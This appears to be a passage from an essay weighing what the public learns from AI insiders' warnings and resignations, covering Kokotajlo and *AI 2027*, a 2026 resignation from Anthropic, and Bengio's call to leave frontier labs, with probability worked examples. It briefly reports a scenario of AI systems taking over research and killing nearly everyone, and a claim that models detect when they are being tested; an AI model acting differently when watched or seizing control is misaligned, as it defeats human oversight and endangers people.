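Kokotajlo's sacrifice was strong evidence that he meant what he said, but it was not evidence about whether OpenAI could control a superhuman machine. The new information was about the contracts. After journalists reported on them in May, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he was embarrassed and that the company had never taken back anyone's earned shares. OpenAI dropped the terms, and Kokotajlo kept his shares. In June, he and 12 other current and former employees of AI companies called for a right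 to warn the public about risks. OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record and agreed that rigorous debate was crucial.

In April 2025, a year after he left, Kokotajlo published a fuller argument with Scott Alexander and three other writers. *AI 2027* is a month-by-month story in which AI systems take over AI research and improve faster and faster. In one of its two endings, they kill nearly everyone. US Vice President J. D. Vance said he had read it.

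Kokotajlo's time at OpenAI probably helped *AI 2027* find readers, as did his 2021 forecast, which had anticipated much of the later boom in chatbots. Alexander also brought a large audience and made the story easier to read, so we can't tell from this case how many readers an insider's name alone would have attracted.

But the scenario came with a forecasting model that readers could check. In June 2025 a pseudonymous physicist called titotal read the model's code and found that it predicted early dates almost regardless of how capable it assumed current AI to be. Kokotajlo's colleagues accepted some of the criticisms and later published a new model with later dates. An unknown critic had got a famous forecaster's team to correct its work, though many people who had heard of *AI 2027* through the news probably never heard about the correction.

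### Coxon's resignation from Anthropic

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced in seven posts on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on the first and largest stage of training models, and he accused both companies of racing towards self-improving superintelligence. According to *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026), the posts had 169 million views within five days, 28 times as many as Jan Leike's 2024 resignation from OpenAI. Leike had jointly led OpenAI's work on aligning superhuman AI and was much better known among alignment researchers than Coxon.

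Coxon's personal reputation therefore can't explain the attention, and neither can the originality of the argument. Lichtenberg (2026) pointed out in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that others had already said much the same thing. Anthropic's name must have helped. AI was also far more capable than in 2024, and several AI companies had recently been involved in hacking incidents.

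Coxon's colleagues also backed him up. According to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), Coxon wrote that many executives and senior researchers choose their words to sound sensible in the press but express fear in private. Hubinger, by then the head of alignment science at Anthropic, publicly replied that Coxon was correct. Stanciuc's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026) reports that Hubinger also said the company had no plan yet and put the chance of human extinction within the decade above 10%.

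The main new information was what the builders of AI say in private. Outsiders could not have learned this from a research paper, although it shows what the builders believe rather than whether they are right. Coxon also said that models can now detect when people are testing them, but AI companies had already published evidence of this.

Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that Coxon gave up equity to leave, which is a costly signal. This matters most to people who suspect that AI companies exaggerate the danger to make their products seem powerful. Even if the sacrifice proved that Coxon had thought hard about the danger and meant every word, the reader in the earlier worked example would move only from 0.58, the figure for an endorser whose habits are unknown, to 0.65, because a sincere person can still be mistaken.

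Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed, and then published a plan for continuing to build AI. Amodei had been warning about AI for years, so his agreement is more like that of the advocate in the first example than that of the sceptic. Hubinger's reply is somewhat more informative, since he still worked for Anthropic and had an obvious reason not to say that it lacked a plan.

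paddo concluded that Coxon and Amodei had never disagreed about the facts. They certainly drew different conclusions about what to do. Anthropic has long argued that if powerful AI is coming anyway, it is better to have developers who care about safety at the frontier. A person could accept Coxon's estimate of the danger and still find that argument convincing, or reject it because such companies speed up the race. The thread gave readers little help in choosing. Forlini (2026) complained that Coxon did not tell the public what it was supposed to do, although he did ask other employees to rethink their work, as The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026) noted.

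By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also resigned, and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when necessary. On 8 October Bengio put the request to employees more directly in an essay called "If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies".

If many people follow Bengio's advice, outsiders will learn less from each departure. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a researcher saw something alarming inside a company, and that the researcher resigns with probability 0.20 after seeing it and 0.02 otherwise. A resignation then raises the chance that the researcher saw something alarming to 91%. If people come to expect any safety-minded researcher to resign, and the probabilities rise to 0.50 and 0.30, a resignation raises that chance only to 63%. Outsiders will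 also learn less from the reassurances of those who stay, because their most worried colleagues will have left.
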